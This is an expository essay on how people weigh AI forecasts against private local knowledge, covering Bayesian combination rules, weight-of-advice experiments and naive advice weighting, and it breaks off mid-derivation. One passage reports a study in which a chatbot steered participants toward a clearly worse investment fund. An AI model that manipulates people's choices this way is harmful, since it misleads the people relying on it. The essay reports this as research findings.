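# How People Combine AI Forecasts with Local Knowledge They Alone Hold

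## What an AI forecast leaves out and how its influence is measured

An AI forecast is a prediction that a machine-learning model computes from data. It might give the date the rains will begin, next month's sales of a product, or the chance that a patient has pneumonia. The people who receive such forecasts often know something about the case that nobody gave the model. For example, a farmer deciding when to sow may see a forecast on her phone that steady rain will begin in ten days. That morning she dug a hand's depth into her field to check how dry the soil was, and saw none of the high cloud that usually comes a week or two before the rains in her district. The forecast uses satellite data and decades of past weather, far more information than she could take in, but not her observations. How she should combine the two, and how people in her position actually do so, are questions for economists,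 psychologists, doctors and managers as well as meteorologists.

Private information is anything with predictive value that a person knows and the forecast does not use. Shared information is evidence that both the person and the forecast have already used. Information can be private even when many people know it. If a whole village sees a clear sky, that observation is private as long as no model has used it. If the satellite images behind the forecast already cover that sky, the observation is shared. A model may also receive the image but miss a local pattern that farmers in the district rely on, in which case the pattern is still private.

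*Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2023), an experiment with radiologists, defines contextual information as information that humans have and the AI does not. In the model in *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration* (Amin, Bennouna and colleagues, 2026), a person with private information receives an AI recommendation, and its benefit depends partly on what it adds to what the person already knows. A forecast built only on things a farmer knows is of little use to her, and if she knows only what went into the forecast, she has no evidence with which to improve it.

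### What AI forecasts cover in 2026

Public weather agencies now run AI models in their daily service. *AI 기상예측 모델, 슈퍼컴퓨터 예보를 넘어섰나* (Lee, 2026) reports that the US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration put a global AI model into operation in December 2025. It finishes a 16-day forecast in about 40 minutes, using 0.3% of the computing that the agency's physics-based model needs. The AI model of the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF) outperformed physics-based models by up to 20% on tropical storm tracks. But in a May 2026 study that Lee also reports, a physics-based model consistently outperformed three AI models on record-breaking heat, cold and wind. ECMWF's *AIFS-SUBS* (2026) presents experimental AI forecasts up to six weeks ahead, which is long enough to matter for sowing. India's government has already sent AI forecasts of the monsoon to farmers' phones.

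The best AI systems now forecast world events roughly as well as the best people. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*, from July 2026, reports that several systems are statistically level with superforecasters, people with an exceptional record of predicting such events. The human data in that comparison date from 2024, and the institute has extrapolated from them since. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, uses more recent human forecasts. Ten professional forecasters from the platform Metaculus beat a team of the ten best bots by 0.26 points a question, a margin that chance could easily produce. The gap was 20 points in the second quarter of 2025. Most of these systems are specialised; Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, places general models such as ChatGPT and Claude about six months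 behind them.

Such contests use questions on which both sides can look up much the same evidence, so they measure skill with public information and leave out private knowledge, such as the state of a farmer's field or a customer's unannounced plan. Byun and Wilder (2026), in *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty*, compared the errors of people and language models on forecasting and social science benchmarks and found them positively correlated, meaning the two tend to miss in the same direction. This would be expected if both rely on the same sources, but similar ways of interpreting the evidence could also cause it.

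When Agarwal and colleagues varied the information professional radiologists had for making diagnoses, good AI predictions did not improve their performance on average, but contextual information did. "We're stuck between distrust and dependence," Pranav Rajpurkar, a co-author of the study, told the Radiological Society of North America (RSNA, 2025). Since the experiment, he and the physician Eric Topol have argued for a clear separation between the work of AI systems and that of radiologists.

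Businesses face the same difficulty when they forecast demand. *Human-Algorithm Collaboration with Private Information* uses online experiments to study a setting where an algorithm predicts better than people on average, but people sometimes know something it lacks. For example, a model that forecasts more accurately than a shop's manager across a thousand products may still be badly wrong about one whose largest buyer has just told her he is closing down.

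### Local knowledge and its shrinking territory

The classic account of local knowledge comes from an argument against central economic planning. Hayek (1945), in *The Use of Knowledge in Society*, distinguished scientific knowledge, the general rules that a body of experts can hold, from "the knowledge of the particular circumstances of time and place", such as where to find cargo for a half-empty steamer or which machine is standing idle. Hayek argued that this local knowledge never reaches the planner because statistics lump together things that differ in location, quality and other particulars, and a decision may depend on those differences. The decision therefore has to stay with the "man on the spot", who also needs news of the wider economy, which prices supply in condensed form. A forecast also brings a farmer outside news, but it contains only the data that somebody fed into the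 model, whereas a price takes in local knowledge because it moves when people act on what they know.

Brynjolfsson and Hitzig (2025), in *AI's Use of Knowledge in Society*, argue that AI has weakened Hayek's premise. Digitisation opens up old archives and operating records. Models trained on vehicle telemetry and transcripts of workplace conversations pick up know-how that nobody had written down and find patterns that no person could list. They also challenge Hayek's own examples. A shopkeeper might once have known more than a distant executive about half-filled truck journeys, surplus stock or a customer's loyalty to peppermint ice cream, but they argue that machine-learning systems using Walmart's detailed sales records can now reverse that advantage.

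On this view, private information shrinks as AI forecasts take in new inputs. A soil probe supplies some of what only the farmer knew, a digitised patient history some of what only the doctor knew, and a sales team's messages the cancelled order that only the manager had heard about. Weather services are changing in a related way. Forecasters normally begin by estimating the current state of the atmosphere, blending observations from satellites, stations and aircraft with a short-range forecast. ECMWF's *From observations to forecasts* (2026) describes a system that skips this step and predicts directly from the observations. In principle, such a system can take data from a new kind of instrument as one more input.

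The argument works best for knowledge that leaves a record as a by-product, such as a sale. A farmer's look at her soil leaves no record unless someone installs a probe or asks her. Hayek also insisted that economic problems arise only from change, and someone usually knows about a recent change before any database records it. So the category of knowledge that only local people hold shrinks but doesn't disappear. As the model's inputs grow, the person on the spot can also no longer be sure which facts only she knows. For example, last year's forecast may have left out her river gauge, while this year's may include it.

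### Evidence, circumstances and opinion

People bring more than evidence to a forecast, and studies of whether they "use" it can easily run different things together.

Private evidence is information about the event being forecast. If a shower has fallen up the valley, where there is no gauge, the rains may be nearer than the forecast suggests, and anyone who learns of the shower should revise the date. Private circumstances change the best action but not the probability of the event. Under Byun and Wilder's rule for a yes-or-no investment that costs *c* and pays 1 if it succeeds, one should invest when the probability of success is at least *c*. Suppose that early sowing succeeds only if the rains arrive on time, and that two farmers both accept a forecast that gives this a 60% chance. For one of them, seed and labour cost half of what a successful early crop would bring, so *c* is 0.5 and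 she should sow early. Her neighbour must borrow to buy the seed, which raises *c* to 0.7, and should wait. A researcher who saw only the sowing dates might wrongly conclude that the neighbour had ignored the forecast.

Similarly, a farmer with a well can irrigate seedlings through a dry spell, so the exact date of the rain matters less to her. A single observation can also help in judging both what the crop needs and what the weather will do. Dry soil matters a good deal for how much rain the seed will need and perhaps a little for predicting when rain will come.

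A prior opinion is what the person expected before seeing the forecast. It may rest on private evidence, habit, the memory of one bad season, or the same public outlook that went into the model. *Eliciting Human Judgment for Prediction Algorithms* tries to separate these sources by changing the question. It proposes asking people how much the algorithm should adjust its forecast to account for information that they have and it has not used, instead of the usual request for their own forecast. A farmer who has merely always expected late rains should answer "not at all". A farmer who has watched one hillside for thirty seasons is a harder case, because those observations may sound like opinion but still be useful evidence. They count as evidence if they would improve the prediction of somebody who already had the forecast.

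### The judge-advisor experiment

Psychologists usually measure the influence of advice with a procedure called the judge-advisor system. A participant, the judge, first gives an initial numerical estimate of some quantity. The judge then sees an adviser's estimate of the same quantity and gives a final one, sometimes with a payment for accuracy. The adviser may be a person, several people or an algorithm, and need not give reasons for the estimate. *A meta-analysis of the weight of advice in decision-making* (Bailey, Leon and colleagues, 2022) pooled 129 data sets from studies that used this procedure, with 17,296 participants.

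Love, Gronau and colleagues (2024) ran a version with a machine as adviser (*In human–machine trust, humans rely on a simple averaging strategy*). Their 89 participants looked at a rectangle filled with blue and orange pixels and used a slider to estimate the share of each colour. They then saw a bot's recommendation on a second slider and answered again. After each round they saw the true proportion, so over many rounds they could learn how accurate the bot and they themselves were.

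The two answers and the advice give the weight on advice:

weight on advice = (final estimate − initial estimate) / (advice − initial estimate)

Suppose the farmer expects the rains in 20 days before she looks at her phone. The forecast is 10 days, and she settles on 15. Her weight on advice is (15 − 20) / (10 − 20), or 0.5. It would have been 0 if she had stayed at 20 and 1 if she had adopted the forecast. The mean in experiments on advice-taking is typically about 0.3. The measure has also been used outside psychology laboratories. For example, *An online randomised controlled trial of prognosticating imminent death* applied it to clinicians who estimated, before and after advice, the probability that patients with advanced cancer would live another two weeks.

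The formula divides by zero when the initial estimate already equals the advice, and the clinicians' trial excluded such cases. The trial also capped values above 1 at 1, as *Sleep Deprivation and Advice Taking* did, on the ground that a judge has no reason to give advice more than full weight. A judge with private information can have a reason. Suppose that a clinician and an algorithm, using independent evidence, each estimate a 30% chance of survival for a kind of patient who usually survives. The combined evidence is worse than either piece alone, so the right final estimate is below 30%. The formula is undefined in that case. The sleep study's version also ignores the direction of movement, so a judge who goes from 400 km to 350 km after advice of 500 km scores 0.5, the same as one who goes to 450 km.

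Averages can also mislead. Love and colleagues point out that a judge who ignores the advice in 70% of cases and adopts it completely in the other 30% has a mean weight of 0.3 without ever compromising. They therefore had each participant make many similar judgements and plotted how far each person's answers moved against how far the advice was from their initial answers. Some participants trusted distant advice less and some trusted it more, but simple averaging was the most common pattern.

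Experimenters have to ask people for an initial estimate, and *The Effect of Explicit Prior Judgment Elicitation on Belief Change*, by Himmelstein and Budescu, examines whether asking changes how people revise their beliefs. Outside the laboratory, nobody asks a farmer for her estimate before she reads the forecast. She may never have formed one, and a researcher in the field may have only her sowing date from which to judge the forecast's influence.

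The most serious limitation of a weight is that it measures how much a forecast influenced someone, not whether that influence was justified. Bailey and colleagues give 0.5 as the rational weight when the two estimates are independent, which suits a judge and an adviser of similar skill. Even a plain opinion has some value then, because the errors of independent estimates partly cancel. Suppose three farmers each estimate 20 days, see a forecast of 10, and settle on 15, giving them all a weight of 0.5. The first had chosen 20 out of habit and knew nothing that the forecast had left out, so she should have moved most of the way to 10. The second had seen a strong local sign of delay that no instrument had detected, and should have stayed nearer 20. The third had evidence about as good as the model's and independent of it, so 15 was right. Distinguishing these cases requires a rule for combining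 evidence.

The farmer also cannot settle the matter in time by checking who was more accurate. *Epistemology Gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions* (Ferrario, Facchini and Durán, 2026) makes this point about the usual test of success, which is whether a person with an AI makes smaller errors than either would alone. Researchers can apply that test only once they know the outcomes, and its result summarises a whole set of cases. To judge the weight a person gave a single forecast, they need to know what she knew when she chose it. Researchers in a laboratory can arrange for that by handing out the private information themselves, much as Agarwal and colleagues controlled whether a radiologist saw the contextual information.

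## How a forecast and a private observation should be combined

A farmer who has a forecast and has also seen a sign of rain needs to know how strongly the sign points to rain and how much of that evidence the forecast already reflects. Probability theory combines these with the forecast to give a single probability of rain, which researchers can use as a benchmark for what people do.

### Yes-or-no events

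Suppose the farmer wants to know whether the rains will begin in the next ten days. Past records for this date put the chance at 30%, and the AI forecast puts it at 60%. She has also noticed a change in the evening wind, which in her experience is twice as common when the rains are about to begin as when they are not.

The calculation is easiest in odds, the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't. A 30% chance is odds of 0.43, and a 60% chance is odds of 1.5. By Bayes's rule, a piece of evidence multiplies the odds by its likelihood ratio, which is how many times as often that evidence appears when the event happens as when it doesn't. The farmer's sign has a ratio of 2, so with only the records and the sign, she would double 0.43 to 0.86, a 46% chance. The AI's evidence raised the odds from 0.43 to 1.5, so its ratio is 3.5. If the sign and the AI's evidence are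 independent given the outcome, she can multiply by both ratios in full, which gives 0.43 × 3.5 × 2 = 3, a 75% chance.

The same answer follows from the two probabilities and the past record:

combined odds = (AI's odds × person's odds) / prior odds

The prior odds come from the past record, before the AI's or the person's evidence. Both sets of odds on the top line include them, so the division removes one copy. *Robust Forecast Aggregation* (Arieli, Babichenko and Smorodinsky, 2017) gives a version for any number of forecasters and credits it to Bordley (1982). *Prior-Agnostic Robust Forecast Aggregation* (Chen, Peng and Tang, 2026) gives an example in which the prior odds are 4 and two forecasters each give odds of 8. The correct combined odds are 16, a probability of 94.1%, but multiplying without dividing gives 64, or 98.5%. The farmer's event starts out less likely than not, so skipping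 the division makes her probability too low. It gives 56%, which is lower than the AI's forecast alone.

Averaging is worse still. The mean of 60% and 46% is 53%, so a sign of rain has lowered her estimate. Her 46% is below the AI's 60% only because she started from the 30% in the records. Her observation and the AI's forecast both raise the chance of rain above that rate, so they don't conflict.

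Someone who sees the two percentages but doesn't know the past record cannot do much better in this case. Arieli and colleagues suggest using the average of the two forecasts as a stand-in for the prior, which again gives 53%. Chen and colleagues' rule, which multiplies the two odds and raises the result to the power 0.585, gives 54%. Their rule limits the worst-case loss in squared error to 0.026, compared with 0.0625 for simple averaging, but it cannot supply the missing 30%. *Are You Smarter Than a Random Expert?* (2021) studies a different class of problems and reaches the compatible result that moving the average away from a known prior improves substantially on simple averaging.

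An easier method for the farmer is to double the AI's odds. For this she needs no past record, only to know how strong her sign is. But she will overestimate its strength if she remembers the years when the wind changed and the rains followed, but forgets those when the wind changed and the rains didn't come.

The sign and the forecast are independent given the outcome if, among the occasions when the rains did begin, the sign was equally common whether the AI had given a high probability or a low one, and the same holds among the occasions when they didn't. The two will still tend to agree overall, because both track the rain. Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi (2026), in *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?*, treat this independence as an idealised baseline, in which neither the person nor the AI has access to the other's output before judging. Keeping them apart doesn't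 guarantee independence, because a farmer who has never seen the forecast may have heard on the radio the same rainfall readings that went into it.

### Dates and amounts

For a date or an amount, the benchmark is a weighted average. Suppose the AI forecasts that the rains will begin in 10 days, while the farmer's own observation, taken alone, points to 20. Let *P* be the variance that remains once she has the forecast, which is the average squared error of a forecast that is right on average. Let *v* be the variance of the noise in her observation. If the two errors are independent, an estimate that puts weight *w* on the observation has an average squared error of (1 − *w*)²*P* + *w*²*v*. This is smallest when

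*w* = *P* / (*P* + *v*)

When the errors also follow the normal, bell-shaped curve, no other way of combining the two numbers does better. *Forecast combinations* (2022), a review of more than fifty years of research, traces the general approach to Bates and Granger, who in 1969 proposed weighting forecasts in inverse proportion to their past squared errors. With two sources, their method gives the same weight.

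The next table holds the farmer's observation fixed, with a typical error (standard deviation) of six days, and improves the forecast.

| Typical error of the forecast | Right weight on her observation | Right estimate | Squared error with the right weight | Squared error if she keeps a weight of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 days | 0.5 | 15 days | 18 | 18 |
| 3 days | 0.2 | 12 days | 7.2 | 11.25 |
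| 2 days | 0.1 | 11 days | 3.6 | 10 |

Her observation is as accurate in the last row as in the first, but in the last row it should get only a fifth of the weight. A farmer who relies less on her own signs after the forecasts improve may therefore be right to do so, and a researcher cannot call the change neglect without estimating *P* and *v*. Once the forecast's typical error has fallen to three days, she does worse by continuing to split the difference, which gives a squared error of 11.25, than by following the forecast alone, which gives 9.

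The observation also reduces the squared error by only 1.8 in the second row, compared with 18 in the first, so there is less reason to walk out and make it.

When the forecast is a probability, the sign's likelihood ratio stays at 2 however good the forecast is, provided the evidence remains independent. But better forecasts are more often near 0 or 100%, where doubling the odds changes the probability less. For example, the sign raises a 60% forecast to 75%, but a 95% forecast only to 97%.

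The formula for *w* applies only if the estimate of "20 days" comes from the observation alone. If the farmer has already blended it with the usual date of the rains, and the forecast also draws on past dates, she counts those dates twice. This is the same error as multiplying odds without dividing by the prior.

### Overlap and correlated errors

If the AI had already used the farmer's sign, perhaps because a nearby weather station measures the wind, the right answer to the first example is 60%. Doubling the odds would count the sign twice, a mistake that radiologists also appear to make with AI predictions. If the farmer does not know whether the station exists, she cannot tell from the two numbers, 60% and 46%, whether the right answer is 60% or 75%.

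When the forecast and her observation partly overlap, the right answer lies between those for no overlap and full overlap. She needs the likelihood ratio among occasions with the same forecast. Suppose that, when the AI forecasts a 60% chance of rain, the wind change is only 1.4 times as common before rain as otherwise, because the model already captures part of the same pattern through air pressure. The probability of rain is then 68%.

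Two pieces of evidence can also be more informative together than separately. Arieli and colleagues construct a case in which two forecasters each receive one of two signals, and the event happens exactly when the signals differ. Either signal alone leaves the chance at 50%, but anyone who sees both knows the outcome. The two 50% forecasts don't reveal it, so in such a case the farmer would need to know the AI's evidence as well as its forecast.

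Amin and colleagues define overlap as the share of the AI's information that is redundant given what the person knows. In their model, the person and the AI each draw on parts of a common pool of sources. If the pool open to the AI is fixed, overlap stays roughly constant as the AI uses more of it. Overlap in the model therefore depends mainly on the field of work, and a stronger AI does not necessarily make a person's knowledge more redundant. This result would not apply if the AI gained access to a new kind of source, such as soil probes in farmers' own fields.

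For dates and amounts, overlap shows up as correlated errors. If *C* is the covariance of the two errors, which is positive when they tend to miss in the same direction, the best weight on the private observation becomes

*w* = (*P* − *C*) / (*P* + *v* − 2*C*)

In the second row of the table, the typical errors are three days for the forecast and six for the farmer. If their errors have a correlation of 0.5, *C* equals 9, the same as *P*, and her observation should get no weight. At higher correlations, the weight is negative. With a correlation of 0.8 it is −0.33, and the best estimate is 6.7 days, which is further from her estimate of 20 than the forecast is. If the same factors cause errors in both estimates, and larger errors in hers, then an estimate from her that is far above the forecast suggests that the forecast is also too high. *Early Warning with Calibrated and Sharper Probabilistic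 Forecasts* (2011) derives the general condition under which combining two such forecasts reduces squared error.

Shared evidence is only one cause of correlated errors. An unforeseeable storm will cause errors in both the farmer's and the model's predictions, even if those predictions were based on entirely different observations.

In practice few people could estimate *C*. A farmer sees the rains begin once a year, so after ten years she has ten pairs of errors, some from models that have since been replaced. *Forecast combinations* reports that in large comparisons from the 1970s and 1980s, weights that ignored correlations did better than weights that tried to account for them, because the correlations were so poorly estimated. The review also describes weights based only on recent errors, which adapt when a forecaster changes but are noisy if the period is short. Ignoring correlation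 can therefore be sensible for someone with little data, but it is still risky if she has good reason to think the model used the same evidence she did.

### When nobody knows how the errors are related

A forecast is calibrated if its probabilities match how often the predicted events happen, so that it rains on 60% of the occasions when the forecast gives a 60% chance of rain. Knowing that two sources are calibrated is not enough to combine them safely, as Peng, Garg and Kleinberg (2024) proved in *A No Free Lunch Theorem for Human-AI Collaboration*. Their result covers every fixed rule that turns the two sources' probabilities into a yes-or-no prediction, such as averaging them or following the more confident source. Unless the rule essentially always follows the same source, it will be less accurate in some situations than the worse of the two.

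The proof has an exception for certainty, so a farmer who can see the rain falling should overrule any forecast. Being 95% sure isn't enough, because 95% is how often she is right across all the occasions when she feels that sure. She may be right much less often on the occasions when the AI disagrees with her.

Peng and colleagues identify two ways around this problem: independent predictions, or data on how both sources' predictions relate to outcomes. A small example from Tang and Zhang (2026), in *Algorithmic Expert Aggregation*, shows how much such knowledge can help. Adapted to the farmer, the example has three equally common kinds of week, with rain chances of 10%, 50% and 70%. The AI gives the third 70% but cannot tell the first two apart, so it gives both 30%. The farmer gives the first 10% but cannot tell the other two apart, so she gives both 60%. If the AI gives 30% and she gives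 10%, the correct chance is 10%. If the AI gives 70% and she gives 60%, it is 70%. If the AI gives 30% and she gives 60%, it is 50%, which neither of them gave. Somebody who knows which kinds of week each source cannot tell apart can work out all three answers, but no single weighting of the two forecasts would produce them.

Giving more weight to the less accurate source can greatly increase error. *Human-Algorithm Collaboration* (Donahue, Chouldechova and Kenthapadi, 2022) gives an example in which doctors grade the severity of a disease with an average error of 0.75 grades, compared with 0.5 for an algorithm. The doctors do better than the algorithm on half of the cases. If they rely mainly on the algorithm for those cases and mainly on themselves for the rest, the combined error is 0.79, worse than either alone. Following the better source in each half would reduce it to 0.43.

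Byun and Wilder study how a person can use an AI's forecasts when she doesn't know how good the AI is. In their main model, she knows how accurate her own predictions are and how they vary with the AI's, but not how closely the AI's forecasts track the truth. They argue that this is realistic for a scientist using a language model, who can collect hundreds of forecasts in an afternoon but must run an experiment to check each one. She wants a rule that gives the AI some weight and is certain to reduce her expected squared error for any AI quality she considers possible.

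Write θ for the truth and *H* for her own prediction. Let δ be the lowest covariance between the AI's prediction and the truth that she considers possible, and γ the highest covariance between her errors and the AI's. A rule that gives the AI positive weight and is sure to help exists if and only if

γ < δ × Var(*H* | θ) / Var(*H*)

The fraction on the right is the share of the variation in her predictions that is noise. The errors she has in common with the AI must be smaller than the guaranteed link between the AI's forecasts and the truth, multiplied by that share. If their errors are uncorrelated or negatively correlated, any guaranteed link is enough. Otherwise, the condition becomes stricter as she becomes more accurate. With δ at 0.4, γ must be below 0.2 if half of the variation in her predictions is noise, and below 0.08 if only a fifth is.

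An identity in Byun and Wilder's proof reduces the condition to a simpler one, that the AI's predictions are certain to covary more with the truth than with her own predictions. If they do, the AI can help predict her errors. The difficulty comes from her uncertainty about how good the AI is. If she knew exactly, almost any information it added would be useful. The theorem compares the combination only with her unaided judgement, so it doesn't show that she would do better than someone who simply followed the AI, which matters when the AI is the better forecaster.

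Byun and Wilder found positive correlations between human and model errors using GPT-5 models, which newer systems have since overtaken. The correlation was 0.963 on ForecastBench, with 7,383 human forecasts, and 0.216 on predictions of the results of 43 social science survey experiments. Byun and Wilder tried to lower these correlations with prompts that, for example, asked the model to correct likely human errors or argue against the obvious answer. Only one of the 12 combinations of prompt and task, contrarian reasoning on the survey experiments, produced a negative correlation (−0.338). Combining the human and model predictions in that case cut the squared error from 0.0052 to 0.0049.

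The correlation of 0.963 probably overstates how much people and models share. When an outcome is either 0 or 1, its unpredictability enters both errors. Two forecasters who answered 50% to every question would have perfectly correlated errors without sharing any evidence. The mean squared errors are also strangely high, at 0.514 for the human forecasts and 0.451 for the model's, when answering 50% every time would give 0.25. The survey result is less open to this objection and is still positive. But a farmer with private information may be in a better position than these correlations suggest.

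### When to discard private information

Amin and colleagues measure the value of information by how much it would reduce a person's expected loss if she used it perfectly. They apply this to what an AI adds to a person's knowledge, but it works equally well in the other direction. Write *v*(*A*) for the value of the forecast alone and *v*(*A*, *H*) for its value together with the private information. The private information then adds

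*v*(*H* | *A*) = *v*(*A*, *H*) − *v*(*A*)

*Explaining and Improving Information Complementarities in Multi-Agent Decision-making* (2025) uses a similar measure and also applies it both ways. If we leave aside the effort of using private information, this difference is the loss from discarding it, so discarding it is correct only when the difference is zero.

The difference is always zero if the outcome is independent of the private information once the forecast is known, as when the AI in the earlier examples had already used the wind sign. It can also be zero when the information is new but could not change what the person does. In the example of the two farmers, early sowing was worthwhile for one if the chance of timely rain was above 50%, and for her neighbour if it was above 70%. Suppose both have the 60% forecast, and that the wind changes 40% of the time when timely rain follows and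 20% of the time when it doesn't. If they see the change, the chance of timely rain rises to 75%. If they look and see no change, it falls to 53%. The first farmer should sow either way, so for this decision she loses nothing by not looking. Her neighbour should wait if the forecast is the only information available but sow if the wind changes, and so would lose by ignoring the wind.

Researchers with enough records can test whether people's judgements contain information that a model lacks. In *Auditing for Human Expertise* (2023), Alur, Laine and colleagues pair cases with nearly identical model inputs and randomly swap the experts' predictions within each pair. If the experts use nothing beyond those inputs, the swapped predictions should fit the outcomes about as well as the originals. If the originals fit clearly better, the experts have used other information.

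Alur and colleagues applied the test to emergency doctors deciding whether to admit patients with acute gastrointestinal bleeding. A standard risk score was arguably more accurate than the doctors, but their decisions contained information that the score missed. A hospital that compared only accuracy might have replaced the doctors with the score and lost that information. The test can detect private information only if it has affected a person's predictions, so it can't distinguish a doctor who noticed something important but ignored it from one who noticed nothing.

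## Why people give the forecast the same weight whatever they know

For decades, psychologists have studied how far people move towards advice, mostly by measuring the average weight they give it. *Algorithm appreciation* (Logg, Minson and Moore, 2019) puts that average at 30–35% for advice from other people, less than the 50% that would usually be right. Psychologists call this egocentric discounting. Some blame overconfidence, while others point out that people know the reasons for their own estimate but not the adviser's.

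Bailey and colleagues found that the weight people give advice depends on how the experimenter describes the adviser. It was 32% when the description suggested low quality, 37% when it was neutral and 48% when it suggested high quality. No other factor they examined, including the judge's age, gender and culture, independently predicted the overall weight. But a description such as "expert" or "algorithm" stays the same from case to case, so a judge who relies on it has no reason to change the weight when she knows something the adviser doesn't.

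### Algorithm aversion and algorithm appreciation

Researchers long expected people to discount advice from computers even more than advice from each other. In 1954, the psychologist Paul Meehl argued that statistical formulas predict better than clinical experts. The experts didn't believe it, and similar stories accumulated over the following decades.

The best-known experiments on this "algorithm aversion" are those of Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015). Participants chose between an algorithm's estimates and either their own or another participant's. Those who had seen the algorithm make mistakes were less likely to choose it, even though it was more accurate on average, and they were more forgiving of human mistakes. Logg and colleagues point out that participants in the control conditions chose the algorithm more often than the human estimate. The experiments therefore show how people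 react when they see an algorithm fail, although many later papers cite them as proof that people distrust algorithms in general.

Logg and colleagues tested whether people rely more on advice when they are told it comes from an algorithm. In one experiment, 202 participants guessed a man's weight from a photograph, saw an estimate of 163 pounds (he weighed 164), and guessed again. Some read that the estimate came from an algorithm, and others that it was the average guess of earlier participants. Both descriptions were true, because the algorithm averaged 415 earlier guesses. On average, participants moved 45% of the way from their first guess to the estimate when it was labeled as an algorithm's, and 30% when it was labeled as other people's. The algorithm label also made people rely more on the advice when they forecast the chart positions of songs or guessed who would find whom attractive.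 Other researchers, asked to predict the attraction result, expected the opposite.

This "algorithm appreciation" weakened when participants had to choose between the algorithm's estimate and their own. National security professionals who make forecasts regularly gave the algorithm less weight than lay people did, and were less accurate as a result.

The two sets of findings are compatible, since people had watched the algorithm fail in one and knew it only by its label in the other. Neither shows that people gave the algorithm the right weight. Averaging hundreds of guesses cancels most of their individual errors, so the estimate of 163 pounds deserved much more than half the weight, and even the participants who "appreciated" the algorithm gave it too little. They had no private information to justify giving it less, since they had seen the same kind of photograph as everyone whose guesses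 went into the average.

### How much weight AI advice gets now

Experiments with language models have not produced a single figure to replace the old 30–35%. In an early experiment, *Taking Advice from ChatGPT* (Zhang, 2023), 118 students answered multiple-choice questions in 25 academic subjects, then revised their answers after seeing advice from a GPT model. Neither the advice's label ("AI chatbot" or human "expert") nor its correctness had a significant effect on the weight students gave it.

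Newer chatbots can be highly persuasive. In *AI Persuasion and Financial-Decision Making*, Greubel, Guhling and Herweg (2026) asked participants to choose between two virtual index funds, one of which was so clearly better that nobody had a reason to take the other. A chatbot raised the share choosing the better fund by over 20 percentage points when it promoted that fund, and lowered it by almost 30 points when it promoted the worse one. The effect was just as large when participants learned that the chatbot came from a bank with an interest in their choice. Human advisers with a financial incentive also steered people, but significantly less.

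Advice had no detectable effect on how much people donated in *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (2026). Participants decided how much of £97 to give to charity, some after chatting with a language model, some after chatting with a person and some with no advice. They preferred the model's advice, but both kinds of adviser suggested nearly the same amount on average, about £36, which may be one reason the donations did not differ. Unlike a choice of fund, a donation also has no correct amount that an adviser could know better than the donor.

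Himmelstein and Budescu found in 2023 that people's preference for human or algorithmic forecasting advice did not predict whether or how they used it. Reviews of preferences are therefore limited evidence of how people use advice, and their findings also disagree. MIT Sloan describes a meta-analysis of more than 160 studies with over 80,000 participants, in which people preferred AI when they thought it more capable than humans and saw no need for personalisation, as in predicting a product's sales. When either condition failed, they tended to prefer humans. A farmer, for example, might trust an AI to forecast her district's rainfall but still want a neighbour's advice about her own field. The American Marketing Association's *When Consumers Prefer Human Advice over AI* summarises another meta-analysis, which separates people who must act on advice from those who only judge it, and reports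 a strong "human superiority effect".

*Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) provides the closest thing to a current average. It reanalysed over 41,000 decisions from ten earlier data sets, in which people had an AI adviser for tasks such as diagnosing skin lesions, looking for deepfakes or predicting rearrests. The person's first answer differed from the AI's in about a third of cases. In those cases, people switched to the AI's answer 34% of the time when it was right and 20% of the time when it was wrong. The AI was right in most of the disagreements, so the overall switching rate works out at about 29%, close to the old figure for human advice.

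### Why the average is the wrong thing to measure

The same data show that the average weight on advice reveals little about whether people switch in the right cases. Out of every 100 cases, the person and the AI disagreed in about 34, and the AI was right in 21 of those. People switched to the AI's answer in about ten of the 34 and ended up correct in 17 or 18. With the same number of switches, and so the same average weight on advice, they would have been correct in 23 if they had switched only when the AI was right, and in three if they had switched only when it was wrong.

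Switching every time would have given 21 correct answers, more than people got but fewer than ten well-chosen switches would have given. So advising people to trust the AI more would have helped in these data, and helping them tell when to trust it could have helped more. Berger and colleagues conclude that people rely too little on AI advice and don't distinguish well enough between good and bad advice.

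In most of these tasks, however, the person and the AI were judging much the same material, such as a photograph of a skin lesion, and it is hard to see how anyone could have known which of the two was wrong. A person with private information can have a much better clue. The manager who has heard that one product's largest buyer is closing down has a specific reason to distrust the forecast for that product and no such reason to distrust the others. The weight she gives each forecast should therefore vary widely from one product to the next.

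### Naive advice weighting

Balakrishnan, Ferreira and Tong (2026) tested whether it does, in *Human-Algorithm Collaboration with Private Information*. They suspected that people take a weighted average of their own prediction and the algorithm's, with a weight that stays constant across cases:

final estimate = *w* × algorithm's forecast + (1 − *w*) × initial estimate

They call this naive advice weighting because a person uses the same *w* whether or not she has valuable private information about the case. The weight may still differ between people, so one person's *w* might be 0.2 and another's 0.7.

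A constant weight is a mistake only when the value of the private information changes from case to case.

In their first experiment, 359 online participants predicted the demand for 20 products. Each product had two numbered features, A and B, and its demand followed the formula

demand = 131 + 1.6A + 0.75B + noise

Participants saw both features, A and B, but the algorithm used only A, so B was their private information. The participants were in three groups. B had little effect on demand in one group and a large effect in another. In the third, B had a large effect for some products and little effect for others.

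For a product with A = 50 and B = 100, the algorithm forecasts 131 + 1.6 × 50 = 211. Feature B adds 0.75 × 100 = 75, so the best prediction is 286. For a product with the same A but B = 0, the best prediction is the algorithm's 211.

Now suppose a participant understands B perfectly but overestimates what A implies by 25 units. Her initial estimates are 311 for the first product and 236 for the second. The table shows what happens if she moves her estimate halfway to the forecast both times.

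| | B = 100 | B = 0 |
|---|---|---|
| Algorithm's forecast | 211 | 211 |
| Her initial estimate | 311 | 236 |
| Best prediction | 286 | 286 − 75 = 211 |
| Final estimate with a weight of 0.5 | 261 | 223.5 |
| Weight that gives the best prediction | 0.25 | 1 |

With a weight of 0.5, she relies too much on the algorithm for the first product, where she knows something important, and too little for the second, where she doesn't. Her first answer is 25 units too low and her second is 12.5 too high. No other constant weight corrects both errors. Even the weight that minimises her total squared error, about 0.29, leaves her 4 units too low on the first product and 18 too high on the second.

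A little algebra shows why. Her initial estimate equals the algorithm's forecast plus two other things, her error about A (call it *e*) and her adjustment for B (call it *b*). Putting this into the formula for naive advice weighting gives

final estimate = algorithm's forecast + (1 − *w*) × (*e* + *b*)

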